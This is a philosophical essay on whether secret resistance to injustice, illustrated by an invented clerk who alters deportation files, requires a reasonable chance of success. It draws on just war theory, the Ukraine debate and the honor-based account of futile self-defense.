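# Reasonable Chance of Success as a Condition on Covert Resistance

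## What covert resistance is and why its chances matter

Covert resistance means secretly breaking or obstructing an authority's rules to prevent a wrong, without intending to be identified. People have resisted this way by hiding fugitives, falsifying records and under-reporting harvests. When philosophers and lawyers ask whether someone may do this, they consider, among other things, whether it could have worked. Secrecy makes this question harder to answer than it is for a march or a strike.

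In an invented case, a clerk works in a state registry whose files the deportation office uses to draw up its lists. Some of the people on those lists have every right to stay, and deporting them would be unjust. The clerk secretly alters files so that four of them escape deportation each month. Nobody else knows, and the clerk intends to keep it that way. The clerk still does the rest of the job, including work on other people's deportations, because dismissal would end the alterations. In any month, an auditor might compare two copies of a file, or a colleague might notice a date that does not fit. If the authorities found out, they would respond, perhaps by prosecuting the clerk, reopening the altered files, turning on people who had nothing to do with the scheme, or removing the discretion that made the alterations possible.

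The case is deliberately favorable to the clerk. The wrong is real, the beneficiaries are specific people, and nobody uses violence. The case leaves open whether the scheme works well enough, for long enough, to justify its downsides.

### Telling it apart from its neighbours

Hiding an act is different from hiding its author. In *Disruptive Disobedience*, Edyvane and Kulenovic (2017) discuss the "Anonymous 16", hackers who flooded PayPal's website with data after the company refused service to WikiLeaks. The hackers concealed their names, but the attack was public, and they called it a virtual sit-in. Animal-rights activists have released laboratory animals in secret and publicly acknowledged it afterwards. Neither group fits the definition fully, unlike the clerk, who wants nobody to notice the alteration or who made it.

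Sociologists define covert resistance slightly differently. Hollander and Einwohner (2004), in *Conceptualizing Resistance*, classify resistance by whether the actor intends it and whether other people recognise it. According to the summary in Grinnell College's *What is Resistance?*, they call resistance covert when it is intentional and its target doesn't recognise it, but a culturally aware observer would. An informed observer would also recognise the clerk's alterations as resistance, though the case doesn't require such an observer.

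Most readers will first compare covert resistance with civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent, conscientious and political breach of law, usually aimed at changing a law or policy. Rawls compared it to public speech. The dissenter addresses the majority's sense of justice, gives fair notice and accepts the legal consequences, and this openness serves as a "bond of one's sincerity". The clerk offers no such assurance of sincerity, and giving fair notice would end the scheme immediately.

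Conscientious objection, which Rawls called conscientious refusal, means disobeying a more or less direct order, normally with the authorities' knowledge. A clerk who told the supervisor "I will not process these files" would be an objector, and another clerk would presumably process them instead. Rawls noted that people can sometimes refuse in secret, which he called "conscientious evasion", and gave covert breaches of a fugitive slave law as the example. He did not develop the idea further, and his theory was about nearly just democracies, not evasion.

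Henry David Thoreau, the nineteenth-century American essayist, resisted both openly and covertly. According to the entry *Conscientious refusal* (2015), in a Cambridge lexicon edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, he publicised his refusal to pay tax but kept quiet about his help for escaped slaves. That help was meant to secure their freedom, and it could succeed without bringing the abolition of slavery any closer. The clerk similarly aims to help four people a month, without changing the deportation law.

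Because the clerk is an official, falsifying the record also closely resembles "rule departure". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes this as an official's deliberate decision, on grounds of conscience, not to carry out a duty of the office, as when a jury refuses to convict someone under an unjust law. However, rule departures usually break no law, and they express the official's condemnation of the policy. Falsifying a state record is normally a crime, and it works only as long as nobody takes it to express anything.

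Whistleblowers often work in secret, and some never give their names, but they have to disclose their information. In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, Lai adopts the philosopher Candice Delmas's definition of government whistleblowing: someone acquires and discloses classified information about suspected illegal or unethical conduct, without authorization, and the disclosure amounts to an indictment of the wrongdoing. A clerk who sent copies of the files to a newspaper would be a whistleblower. The disclosure might help far more than four people a month, or it might help no one and the clerk might be dismissed.

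### Two reasons for secrecy

The fullest record of resistance meant to go unnoticed comes from the countryside. In *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* (1989), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that historians had focused on riots and rebellions and overlooked foot-dragging, false compliance, pilfering, desertion and evasion, though much resistance took these forms. In the Malaysian villages where he did his research, farmers were legally required to pay a tenth of their rice harvest as an Islamic tithe. Some never registered their land. Others under-reported it, delivered less than they had declared, or handed over grain that was damp or mixed with stones. In a local sample, the state received less than a fifth of what the law required. The farmers did not riot, demonstrate or petition against the tithe, and it remained officially in force.

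Hungarian peasants in the early 1950s used a method even closer to the clerk's. Under a system of forced crop deliveries, they forged birth certificates so that more villagers counted as over 65 and qualified for a lower quota. Land also disappeared from the records whenever it changed hands, and by 1954 an estimated 1.3 million acres were missing.

These cases show that hidden resistance can work on a large scale, but they are only partly encouraging for the clerk. Scott's peasants acted in great numbers, mostly for themselves and their families, while neighbours kept silent and local officials often helped. Their numbers lowered the risk to each of them and meant that one person's capture changed little. The clerk acts alone and for strangers, and the whole scheme fails if the clerk is caught.

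In Scott's account, as in Rawls's example of people who broke the fugitive slave law, resisters hide mainly because open defiance is dangerous. It invites retaliation, so people who can get the same result quietly will do so. Edyvane and Kulenovic think this reason doesn't hold in a functioning democracy, where people can usually protest in public without grave risk, and they look for another. Their test case is that of Aaron Swartz, an American internet activist who hid a laptop in a wiring closet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and downloaded more than 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a digital library of academic journals. Police arrested him in January 2011. He faced up to 35 years in prison, and died by suicide in January 2013.

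In a manifesto, Swartz had urged people with access to such libraries to copy the contents and share them freely. His lawyers denied that he meant to share these articles, but Edyvane and Kulenovic assume that he did, and they read the download as the first step in a plan to make paywalls unenforceable. They call this "disruptive disobedience". It aims to end a practice that excludes people from resources they need as citizens, not to persuade anybody. They consider secrecy legitimate so far as it makes the disruption more effective.

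Edyvane and Kulenovic admit that it is controversial to claim that paywalls exclude people from citizenship. Their theory also doesn't fit the clerk exactly, because it concerns people who are citizens on paper but lack a citizen's standing, and people facing deportation may not be citizens at all. But the point about secrecy still applies. Even if the clerk ran no personal risk, the alterations would have to stay hidden, because a supervisor who knew of them would reverse them. And if secrecy is justified because it makes the act effective, that justification doesn't apply to a secret act with no prospect of any effect.

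### Justification, excuse and the question of success

The chance of success matters mainly to justifying an act, which means showing that it was permissible in the circumstances. Excusing an act means conceding that it was wrong but showing that the person deserves less blame or none, for instance because of duress or mental illness. If somebody had forced the clerk to alter the files by threatening a child, the clerk would have an excuse, and it would be equally strong if the alterations had saved nobody.

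Lai criticizes as unstable the common view that only open and civil disobedience can be justified in a reasonably just society. Defenders of this view say that people may break the law when doing so serves the values that normally give them reason to obey it, such as justice or a fair hearing for everyone. But a secret act can serve those values too. Secrecy also doesn't make an act more harmful. Protesters who occupy an airport runway, for example, may do far more harm than a leaker who embarrasses a government.

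If covert resistance can be justified at all, it must respect the limits that apply to other harmful acts done for a good end. Necessity requires that no less harmful course open to the resister would prevent the wrong equally well. Proportionality requires that the harm not be excessive in relation to the good the act does. Last resort requires that the resister first try the lawful means that have a real prospect of working. Edyvane and Kulenovic reject this last requirement because a democracy nearly always offers one more election or court ruling to wait for. Their objection is fair in the case of a campaign over copyright, and stronger when someone is about to be deported.

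Just war theorists also require a reasonable prospect of success before anyone resorts to force, and criminal courts look for a causal link between the unlawful act and averting the harm when a defendant pleads necessity. Both do so because an act that cannot succeed adds its own harm and averts none. The clerk's alterations corrupt a public record and may bring suspicion on colleagues, but these harms seem justified by sparing four people each month. If the deportation office worked from its own copies and never consulted the registry, the alterations would do the same harm and spare no one.

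Not every theorist makes success a condition of acting rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a common argument that civil disobedience needs a high probability of producing change, since only change could justify the risks to society. It also reports the reply that disobedience can seem most justifiable when the situation looks hopeless. Rawls treated effectiveness as a matter of prudence. People may exercise their right to civil disobedience unwisely, for example by provoking harsh retaliation, and still have that right. This is plausible for a sit-in, where the harm falls largely on the participants, but less so for the clerk, because much of the harm from failure would fall on people who never agreed to the scheme. Rawls himself said that some allowance had to be made for injury to innocent third parties.

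"Chance" here means the chance of success given the resister's evidence. Swartz did not know that campus security had put a camera in the wiring closet, which identified him when he came back for the laptop. Given the camera, he had almost no chance of getting away unseen. On his own evidence the chance may have been decent, and his decision should be judged by that evidence because nobody can act on facts they have no access to. But sincerely believing that the chance is good is not enough. If the clerk had read a memo announcing an audit and preferred not to think about it, the memo would still be part of the clerk's evidence.

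### What secrecy changes

Scott observes that hunger strikes, black armbands and similar gestures of open protest fail unless they gain attention. Covert resistance, by contrast, aims to produce its effect directly, and it fails if the wrong person notices too soon. If a supervisor spots one of the clerk's altered files before the removal date, the office will restore the entry and deport the person.

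Open protesters also keep secrets for a while. Martin (2017), in *The deceptive activist*, begins with an imagined meeting of anti-war campaigners who plan to tell the police about their protest at an arms factory only after getting into position, because the police would otherwise stop them. They need secrecy only until the protest starts, and then they want attention. The clerk's secret, by contrast, has to last through every removal date, month after month.

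Protesters who fail have still made their case to some people, and they can usually make it again. But if the registry catches the clerk in the first week, before any removal date has passed, the four people are no safer, the public has heard no argument, and the clerk will not get a second try. So a covert act's justification depends much more on its results than an open act's does.

The evidence about those results is poor. A campaigner can count the people at a march and read the next day's papers, but the clerk cannot safely ask a colleague how closely the auditors look at old files, because the question might start an inquiry. After a quiet month, the clerk cannot tell whether nobody has noticed anything or an investigator has begun to watch.

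## The success condition in just war theory

Just war theory is a centuries-old body of moral thought about when and how states may fight. Modern versions usually set six requirements for going to war: a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention, last resort, proportionality and a reasonable prospect of success (the success condition). International law has no success condition, as Lang notes in *Against the Odds* (2024), so a state under attack may lawfully fight however poor its chances. Philosophers disagree about whether it may do so morally, and much of their disagreement is about who bears the harm if the fight fails. The same question arises for the registry clerk, who is not fighting a war but does impose risks on other people.

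### From moral certainty to "serious prospects"

Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, the main founders of the Christian just war tradition, did not require a chance of success. Political Theology's *The Ethics of a Just, Protracted War* credits two Spanish theologians, Francisco de Vitoria and Francisco Suárez, with introducing the requirement to keep a war that began justly from becoming a futile cycle of revenge. The strictest version came from Cajetan, an Italian cardinal who died in 1534. He held that a ruler must be morally certain of victory, meaning that he has no reasonable doubt of it, even if he cannot prove it.

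Suárez relaxed this demand in *De bello*, his treatise on war. According to Mantovanni (2017), in *Brief Notes on the “Just War”’s Theory According to Francisco Suárez*, the treatise grew out of lectures he gave in Rome in 1583–84 and appeared in 1621, after his death. Suárez objected that rulers can hardly ever be certain of winning, that a state sometimes does better to test its strength before it is sure, and that under Cajetan's rule a weak ruler could never make war on a strong one. He asked instead for as much certainty as the ruler could get. For a war of aggression, which he thought could be just if it redressed a serious injury, the chance of victory should normally be at least even, and the ruler should weigh it against the state's need. But a state could fight a defensive war even when it would probably lose, because necessity left it no choice.

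The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, which the Vatican first published in 1992, permits military defense only if, among other things, there are "serious prospects of success". Paragraph 2309, which sets this condition, leaves the judgement to those responsible for the common good. Paragraph 2243 similarly requires a "well-founded hope of success" for armed resistance to an oppressive government. Neither paragraph requires certainty of victory or gives a minimum probability. The US Catholic bishops allowed more latitude in their 1983 pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*. They wanted the condition to rule out hopeless resistance, but they added, in a passage that Political Theology quotes, that "defense of key values, even against great odds, may be a 'proportionate' witness".

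Catholic writers debated the need for certainty again in 2026, in a dispute over war with Iran. Feser (2026), in *Misunderstanding the “just cause” condition of just war doctrine*, holds that it must be morally certain, not merely probable, that a war meets the just war conditions. Some readers replied that several of the authorities Feser had cited require such certainty only about the just cause. Even if Feser is right, his requirement is much weaker than Cajetan's. A ruler would have to be sure that the prospects of success are serious, but could be sure of that without being sure of victory, just as someone can be sure that a coin has an even chance of landing heads without knowing how it will land.

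Still, requiring near-certainty about every condition is demanding. Aloyo (2026), in *A reasonable chance of success and the (low) probability*, considers the odds of meeting several just war requirements together. If a war had a 90% chance of meeting each of the six requirements, and these were independent, it would have only a 53% chance of meeting them all.

### The argument for the condition

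The basic argument is short:

1. War kills and injures people and destroys what they own.
2. Nobody may do harm on that scale unless it serves a good large enough to justify it.
3. A war that cannot achieve its just cause produces no such good.
4. So nobody may wage a war that cannot achieve its just cause.

Eckert defends roughly this argument in *Private Military Companies and the Reasonable Chance of Success*, against people who regard the condition as mere prudence. Eckert holds that a state is imprudent if it brings pointless destruction on itself, but commits an injustice if it imposes that destruction on another country. The point about other countries fits defensive wars badly, because invading soldiers are taking part in the wrong, and it's hard to see why their deaths should count heavily against the people they have invaded. For a defensive war, then, the argument has to rest mainly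 on the harm to the defenders' own soldiers and to civilians.

Critics attack premise 3 most, because a losing side may still weaken the aggressor, deter the next one or get better terms. Eckert replies that success must include prevailing militarily, because if a state could achieve its cause without military success, war would not have been its last resort. This does not seem to follow. In the Winter War of 1939–40, one of the cases covered in Patterson and Joustra's collection *Just War Theory and Likelihood of Success* (2025), Finland lost territory to the Soviet Union but kept its independence. It may have needed to fight to stay independent even though it did not need to win.

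Another problem is that the argument rules out only wars that cannot succeed, and there are hardly any of those. The condition is meant to cover wars that probably won't succeed, and philosophers have two ways of extending the argument to them.

### A minimum chance, or a discount on the good

Lang takes "reasonable" to mean "not very low". On this threshold reading, fighting is wrong if the probability of success is below some minimum, however much good success would bring. The expected-value reading has no minimum. It multiplies the good of success by its probability and compares the result with the harm.

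Suppose two rescue plans would each certainly kill ten bystanders. Plan A has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and Plan B has a 90% chance of saving 20. On average, A saves 100 people and B saves 18, so the expected-value reading strongly favors A. If the threshold is a 25% chance of success, A fails and B passes. A would still fail if it had a 10% chance of saving a million people.

The threshold can be defended even though it rejects plan A, which saves more people on average. Nine times out of ten, plan A kills ten people and saves nobody, and those ten could fairly complain that somebody had gambled with their lives when success was unlikely. A threshold also protects against inflated promises. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 million people has the same average as plan A, and a leader who wants a war can always promise to save more.

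The main problem with a threshold is that whether the condition is met depends on what counts as one act. Suppose ten couriers set out separately with the same warning, each with a 10% chance of getting through. If the threshold is 25%, each journey fails it, but the operation as a whole passes, because the chance that at least one courier arrives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The couriers run the same risks for the same purpose either way. The expected-value reading avoids this problem by counting what each additional courier adds.

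Suárez's rule for offensive wars combined a probability threshold with expected-value reasoning. He wanted at least even odds of victory, but he also told the ruler to weigh those odds against the state's need.

### Whether proportionality already covers it

If the expected-value reading is right, the success condition may not be a separate requirement. Proportionality already compares the good of a war with its harm, and any sensible comparison gives less weight to goods that probably won't be achieved. Uwe Steinhoff reached this conclusion in *The Ethics of War and the Force of Law* (2020). According to Pattison's *In Defence of Jus Ad Bellum Criteria* (2023), Steinhoff keeps only just cause, right intention and proportionality. He regards last resort, legitimate authority and reasonable prospects of success as redundant because they all reduce to proportionality.

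The reduction can be shown in symbols. Let *G* be the good that success would bring, *p* its probability, and *H* the harm that the act does whether or not it succeeds. *H* carries a weight, *w*, because Pattison does not treat proportionality as simple addition, since doing harm is worse than allowing it and intended harm may count for more. The act is proportionate if *pG* > *wH*, or equivalently if *p* > *wH*/*G*.

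Suppose that killing a bystander counts three times as heavily as failing to save someone. Plan A then needs a chance of success above 3 × 10/1,000, or 3%, and it has 10%. Plan B would need more than 3 × 10/20, or 150%, so no chance of success would be enough. There is therefore a minimum probability on the expected-value reading, but it depends on the stakes. A defender of a fixed threshold will say that this leaves out what matters, which is the complaint of people who die for a plan that was always likely to fail. Steinhoff's reduction works only if the weighing already includes that complaint.

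Pattison accepts the reduction at the level of ideal theory and takes it further than Steinhoff does, dropping even the requirement of just cause. In his example, a state goes to war to annex a remote, unpopulated island to which it has no good claim. To calm the other side's civilians, it gives them so much money, technology and medicine that the war saves far more lives than it takes. The war has no just cause, but it is proportionate, and on Pattison's ideal theory that is enough. Many readers will take the example as a reason to reject the theory.

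For actual decisions, though, Pattison wants to keep the standard list. An adviser would not help the president of South Africa by saying that intervention in Ethiopia would be fine so long as it was proportionate. Separate criteria filter out wars that are very unlikely to be proportionate, and they make it harder for leaders to get away with merely asserting that theirs is. Pattison argues this for just cause, legitimate authority and last resort in turn, but he gives the success condition no defense of its own. One defense is that leaders can claim a war is proportionate without committing to much, but if they must also say how it will end and how likely that is, other people can check their answer.

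Nobody can check the clerk's answer, so the part of Pattison's case that depends on holding leaders to account does not apply. But someone who has taken large risks for a secret plan has a strong motive to believe it is working, and asking separately about its chances of success is one of the few available protections against wishful thinking.

### Ukraine and the advantage of the strong

The most common complaint about the condition is that it rewards strength. As Lang puts it, the bigger the bully, the less acceptable it becomes to resist. Nobody would condemn a weak person for standing up to a stronger attacker, and it seems perverse for small countries to be morally required to give in. Suárez had the same worry about Cajetan's rule.

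Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made the complaint urgent. Experts expected Kyiv to fall within a week, and two days into the invasion foreign leaders offered President Volodymyr Zelenskyy a way out of the country. Neilsen (2023), in *Revising, or Rejecting, ‘Reasonable Prospect of Success’ in Just Wars?*, argues that Ukraine did not appear to meet the condition then. This is awkward for "revisionists", who judge war by the standards that apply to individuals and treat success as a strict requirement. They would apparently have had to tell Ukraine not to fight. "Traditionalists" treat success as a matter of prudence that a threat to the community's survival can override. Neilsen asks why they include a condition that is so easily overridden.

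Lang answers the complaint by pointing out that a person cornered by an attacker decides only for themselves, while soldiers fight because their superiors order them to. Soldiers' lives are as precious as anyone else's, and a government that sends them to near-certain defeat wastes those lives. Civilians also die, and an aggressor that has already broken one rule may not respect the rules that protect them. Lang sees no objection in principle to Ukraine's resistance, but insists that the decision must take military and civilian deaths into account.

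This is a good answer, but it doesn't fully resolve the complaint, since a stronger invader still leaves its victim with fewer permissible options. However, a kidnapper who takes more hostages may also limit what the police can permissibly do, and nobody thinks morality therefore favors the kidnapper.

A different objection is that nobody can estimate the chances of success well enough. Morkevičius (2024), in *Likelihood of Success, the Science of War, and the False Security of a Technical Principle*, proposes abandoning the principle, partly for this reason. Scholars know little about what determines how wars end, and a scientific-sounding phrase may hide the fact that judging the chances is an art. Morkevičius also thinks the principle entrenches existing differences in power and makes defensive wars look illegitimate.

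Past forecasts support at least the point about ignorance. In early 1995 rebels had come within twenty kilometers of Freetown, the capital of Sierra Leone. That April the government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company, and by November 1996 the rebels had signed a peace agreement. The agreement required the company to leave, and by May 1997 the civilian government had fallen. Eckert uses the case to show how quickly an estimate of military strength can go out of date. Eckert does not propose dropping the success condition, but thinks it should take hired forces into account.

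Ukraine's chances improved partly because it fought. Zelenskyy stayed, morale held, and by the time Neilsen wrote in March 2023 the United States had committed about $75 billion in aid, $50 billion of it lethal. Estimates that only compared the two armies left this out. A decision to resist should be based on the chance of success if resistance takes place, including the help it may attract. This is a reason to estimate the chance more carefully, but it doesn't make the chance irrelevant, since a government that decides to fight is relying on some estimate of it anyway.

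Neilsen offers two solutions. Just war theorists could count a stalemate, a cease-fire, a weakened aggressor or the survival of most of a country's autonomy as success. Or they could apply the condition only to the conduct of the fighting, not to the decision to go to war. It would still rule out sending troops to certain death, as commanders did at the Nek during the Gallipoli campaign of the First World War. The wider definition of success is plausible for outcomes that leave people better off than surrender would. But Neilsen recognises that it needs a limit, because otherwise almost any defeat could count as a success afterwards.

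Since then, few specialists have defended the condition without changes. Joustra (2024), in *Introduction: Making Sense of “Likelihood of Success” in the Just War Tradition*, sorts the contributors to a special journal issue into "reformers and rejectors", and found no one who would defend the principle on its own. One contributor, Christian Braun, thinks, much as Suárez did, that it matters less in wars of necessity than in wars of choice. Another, Bryan McGraw, would replace it with "likely consequences", including the consequences of doing nothing. The 2025 collection by Patterson and Joustra develops the debate at book length. According to its publisher's description, the condition, taken in isolation, can favor the powerful and virtually invalidate "insurrection, rebellion, or resistance".

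Joustra, whose family took part in the Dutch resistance to the Nazi occupation, gives an example close to the clerk's case. He asks how likely people were to succeed when they blew up German supply lines or hid Jews, and says their chance was almost zero unless the Allies landed. That may be true of driving out the German army. But people who hid a family were trying to keep that family alive, which they could do while the occupation continued, so the chance of liberating the Netherlands is the wrong measure for judging what they did. Their chances still depended partly on the war, because a family could not stay hidden forever.

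### Deciding for other people

Most people accept that a state needs a reasonable prospect of success before it goes to war, but that a person can be justified in self-defense even when the prospect is low. In *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, Uniacke (2014) argues that this difference arises because the success condition rests on assumptions about political authority and responsibility that do not apply to a person defending herself. Many contemporary theorists instead treat war and self-defense as the same kind of thing on different scales.

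Authority might matter because a government decides for millions of people, many of whom would have decided otherwise. It can conscript them, and they can't individually opt out of the war. It also holds its power for their benefit, so it owes them some assurance that their losses serve a purpose. A woman who fights back against a much stronger attacker owes nobody that assurance, whether or not resisting vindicates her honor.

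Helen Frowe, a leading revisionist, explains the same contrast without a special principle for governments. On her view, as Neilsen reports it, individuals may not defend themselves in ways that will probably fail and that expose bystanders to significant harm, and a doomed war is wrong for the same reason. If the woman could resist only by firing into a crowd, with little hope of hitting her attacker, she would not be permitted to shoot. Uniacke's distinction is compatible with this conclusion, since shooting would still be disproportionate.

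Frowe's and Uniacke's accounts differ most when someone has authority over people but few bystanders are at risk, as with a commander whose conscripts hold an isolated fort. Frowe's point about bystanders would have to extend to the conscripts, while Uniacke's account covers them directly. The two accounts mostly agree about someone acting in secret, because on both it matters whether the resister is risking anyone else's life.

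### Where covert resisters stand

Suppose a retired teacher who lives alone leaves food at night for a fugitive in the woods. If the police catch her, she will go to prison. She has no subordinates, and nobody else in the village knows. If only she and the fugitive bear the risk, and the fugitive has accepted it, the success condition does not bind her on Uniacke's account, and Frowe's reasoning gives no ground for stopping her. She may go on even if capture is likely. But the fugitive's acceptance counts only if she has been honest about the odds, because someone who expects the food to keep coming may turn down a better hiding place.

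An organizer who recruits forgers and couriers is in a more complicated position. The recruits are not conscripts, so Lang's point about soldiers under orders applies less to them. Neilsen emphasizes the Ukrainians who volunteered, and asks whether a population that still wants to fight without a reasonable chance of winning doesn't have the right to decide this for itself. Individual volunteers seem to have that right if they know what they're volunteering for.

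Recruits in a secret network often can't judge the odds of success. The organizer may keep couriers from learning how many others the police have arrested, since a captured courier could reveal it, so the couriers have to rely on the organizer's judgement. A courier who has learned names and addresses may not be free to leave either. The more the organizer controls what recruits know and whether they can quit, the more the organizer's responsibility resembles a government's, and the stronger the case for requiring a reasonable chance of success. Volunteers also cannot consent for their families or neighbours.

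The clerk puts at risk colleagues and others who never agreed to the scheme, so Frowe's reasoning about bystanders applies directly. Uniacke's is harder to apply because the clerk has no political authority over these people. The more plausible inference is that anyone who makes such a decision takes on the responsibility that goes with it. It would be strange if the clerk escaped the condition by being a private person, because someone with no right to decide for others could then take worse gambles with their lives than an elected government could.

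Armed resistance movements face this problem too, and just war theorists still apply the condition to them even though they aren't states. Eckert expects a rebel movement to weigh its own strength against its enemy's, just as a government must. But a movement can address its lack of authority by seeking support from the people it claims to fight for, which the clerk can never do. Political Theology holds that a movement must show, gradually if not at the start, that the people gave their support freely, and warns that communist and fascist movements often forced it.

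A movement that fights under the laws of war can also separate the people who take the risk from the people who don't. It chooses who will fight, and those people give up their immunity from attack while the civilians around them keep theirs. Covert resistance inside an office exposes bystanders to the risk, because a clerk who resists is safe only while looking exactly like every other clerk. When an investigator finds an altered file, everyone with access to it is a suspect.

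The clerk's scheme may still be permissible. Because the good at stake is large, the formula above requires only a modest chance of success if the worst that colleagues face is a few weeks of questioning. If a dozen of them would lose their livelihoods upon discovery, the clerk needs a much higher chance of success.

The four people may not have agreed either. One of them might have had a good appeal, which a forged entry in the file could ruin. An average over many months would obscure that loss because it also counts the people who got away, but this person has only one case. A minimum chance of success protects people in that position better than a favorable average does.

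## What counts as success when the harm cannot be stopped

In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw Ghetto took up arms against the Germans who were deporting them to the Treblinka death camp. They did not expect to win or survive. One of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". They had too little chance of stopping the deportations to meet any version of the success condition. Yet few people would say they wronged the Germans they killed.

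### Statman's puzzle

In 2008 the Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman used the uprising to raise a puzzle about self-defense. Hereth (2022), in *Honorable Survivors*, quotes his discussion at length. The puzzle runs as follows:

1. Someone may harm an attacker in self-defense only if the harm achieves the defense.
2. Some victims cannot stop their attackers, whatever they do.
3. So these victims may not harm their attackers, and must submit.
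4. But it seems plainly false that they must submit.

A weaker version of step 1 requires only a reasonable belief that the defense will work. This doesn't help the ghetto fighters, who knew they were almost certain to die. Uniacke is more lenient towards people who defend only themselves, but this doesn't help the fighters either, because she still requires such people to believe that force could fend off the threat to some extent.

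In Frowe's smaller-scale example, Eric is raping Fran and is so much stronger that she cannot stop him, but she can break his wrist. Most people think she may do so. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, shows how strange it would be to deny this. If a dying victim may not even scratch her killer's arm, a friend may not help her do it and perhaps ought to hold her back.

Husak also doubts that real victims are ever certain that resistance is useless. Most would see some chance of preventing a later attack, and even a 1% chance seems enough to justify a scratch. It may not be enough to justify killing, though, so the puzzle about Warsaw remains. *Moral considerations relating to criticism of the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising* reviews moral and ideological criticism of the uprising itself by several rabbis.

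### Honor as the thing defended

Statman's solution is that victims who cannot protect their lives can still defend their honor, which an attacker threatens along with their bodies. He thinks that our worth depends, in some real sense, on how other people judge us, and that an aggressor who treats people as objects degrades them. He prefers "honor" to "dignity" because many people believe that nobody can lose their dignity, and something that can't be lost needs no defense.

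Statman holds that private thoughts about one's own worth are not enough to protect honor. Victims need concrete acts that communicate to the aggressor, to themselves and to an actual or potential audience that they are not "passive objects to be trodden upon". He says at one point that such acts necessarily succeed, and later that they almost necessarily do.

It is unclear how much harm honor can justify. In *Necessity and Liability*, Bowen (2016) imagines a woman who could safely walk away from a would-be killer and call the police. Bowen thinks defending her honor might justify breaking the man's leg, but not killing him. Frowe similarly holds that being treated as someone who may be harmed is less bad than being harmed. This is awkward for Statman, because the ghetto fighters killed people. But Bowen also describes a bigot who flicks a woman's ear because of her race, an insult much worse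 than the physical harm. The insult in a genocide is about as grave as an insult can be, so defending honor against it may justify far more than breaking a leg.

Bowen also questions whether fighting back defends honor at all. If the attacker violates his victim's honor only when he harms her physically, then escaping protects both her body and her honor, and she has no need to fight. If he violates it earlier, her resistance comes too late to defend her honor and can only restore it. But she could also restore it by breaking his wrist when she sees him in a bar the next day, which looks more like revenge than self-defense. Hereth summarizes Bowen's complaint as the claim that honor permits too much. Bowen concludes that honor can justify neither defensive harm nor serious unnecessary harm, though it might justify some harm afterwards.

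Even if resistance expresses a victim's equal status, she may be able to express it without hurting anyone. Gandhi's followers met the brutality of British soldiers on the Salt March with peaceful protest. Statman had argued that someone like Gandhi is protected from degradation because he no longer cares about honor, not because he is nonviolent. Bowen thinks this misses the point, because if violence is merely the conventional way to assert one's honor, people should find a better convention. In *Defending Honor and Beyond*, Ferzan (2018) draws the related conclusion that the acts described by Frowe's version of the theory have expressive but not defensive value.

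### The victims who did not fight

Hereth's objection asks whether victims who do not resist violently keep their honor. If they do, then Fran did not need to break Eric's wrist to protect hers, and an unnecessary harm is unjustified. If they do not, then rape victims who froze and Jews who went to Treblinka without fighting lost their honor and ought to feel ashamed. Hereth finds this second conclusion repugnant, and it is hard to disagree. Hereth also admits that the first answer may be repugnant, since it forbids Fran to break Eric's wrist.

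Statman had partly anticipated this. In 2008 he left open whether victims have any duty to resist, and noted that someone can have a right to defend her honor and still do better not to use it. That answers the charge that he blames victims who don't fight, but not the charge that he thinks less of them. In *Feminism, Honor and Self-Defense* (2023) he rejected Hereth's criticism and maintained that victims who resist violently partly defend themselves by protecting their honor.

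A defender of Statman's view could compare lost honor to stolen money. A robbery victim is poorer but has nothing to be ashamed of, and degradation is likewise something the attacker does to the victim. Hereth replies that if honor means being treated properly, breaking Eric's wrist doesn't secure it. Eric will not start treating Fran properly, decent onlookers never thought less of her, and she can respect herself without hurting anyone.

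This answer is convincing about Eric and the onlookers but less so about Fran, because Hereth concedes that some people cannot live with themselves unless they fight back. Hereth regards these people as unusual and points out that their case cannot vindicate everyone else. But it might still vindicate them, and some of the Warsaw fighters may have been like that.

In *Against Moral Taint*, Benbaji and Statman (2020) defend the honor solution by criticizing the rival view that a victim may kill her attacker because justice favors her, even when killing him isn't expected to protect her. They argue that this view has unacceptable results and fails to explain futile self-defense. They hold that defense must protect some interest of the victim's, and that honor is the best candidate when nothing else can be saved.

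Other philosophers have looked for a reason to resist that doesn't depend on honor. Husak proposes that good should not capitulate to evil, a principle that may have value even if following it benefits nobody. Flanigan (2023) argues in *Futile Resistance as Protest* that the victim resists to express her rejection of the wrong. Bell (2026) argues in *Defensive Desert* that culpable aggressors deserve to be resisted.

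These theories were all built to justify harming the aggressor. Eric's neighbours don't deserve a broken wrist, even if he does. The registry clerk's alterations put at risk colleagues who have degraded nobody. Defending someone's honor might justify exposing the colleagues to a few awkward questions, as many other goods would, but hardly the loss of their livelihoods.

### Whether a hidden act can protect honor

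The clerk is also not a victim of the deportation office. Suppose instead that the clerk belongs to the group facing deportation and that one of the altered files is the clerk's own. Suppose too that the alterations have no effect because the office works from its own copies. If the honor solution can justify covert resistance that saves nobody, it should do so in this case.

Suppose first that protecting honor means showing the aggressor that one is not passive. The clerk then fails to protect it, because the officials see an obedient employee and a file that looks normal. They would learn that the clerk had resisted only if they discovered the alteration, and the scheme depends on their not discovering it.

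The clerk could reach what Statman calls a "potential audience" by leaving a sealed account for historians, much as the ghetto fighters hoped for three lines in history. But the account, rather than the altered files, would then communicate the defiance, and the clerk could write an equally defiant one without altering any files.

Secrecy matters less if honor is really self-respect, because the clerk knows what they have done. Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020) describes how oppression can make people doubt their equal status, and how they may fight back to keep their self-respect even with little prospect of justice.

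People have long disagreed about whether they can keep their self-respect without protesting openly. Boxill (1976), in *Self-Respect and Protest*, traces the dispute to two Black American leaders, Booker T. Washington and W.E.B. Du Bois. Washington thought that people who could do nothing decisive about a wrong should keep quiet and wait, because protest was a servile appeal for sympathy. Du Bois replied that people who never openly expressed outrage would eventually lose their self-respect, however hard they worked against the injustice. Boxill sides with Du Bois and adds that protest helps people know that they respect themselves.

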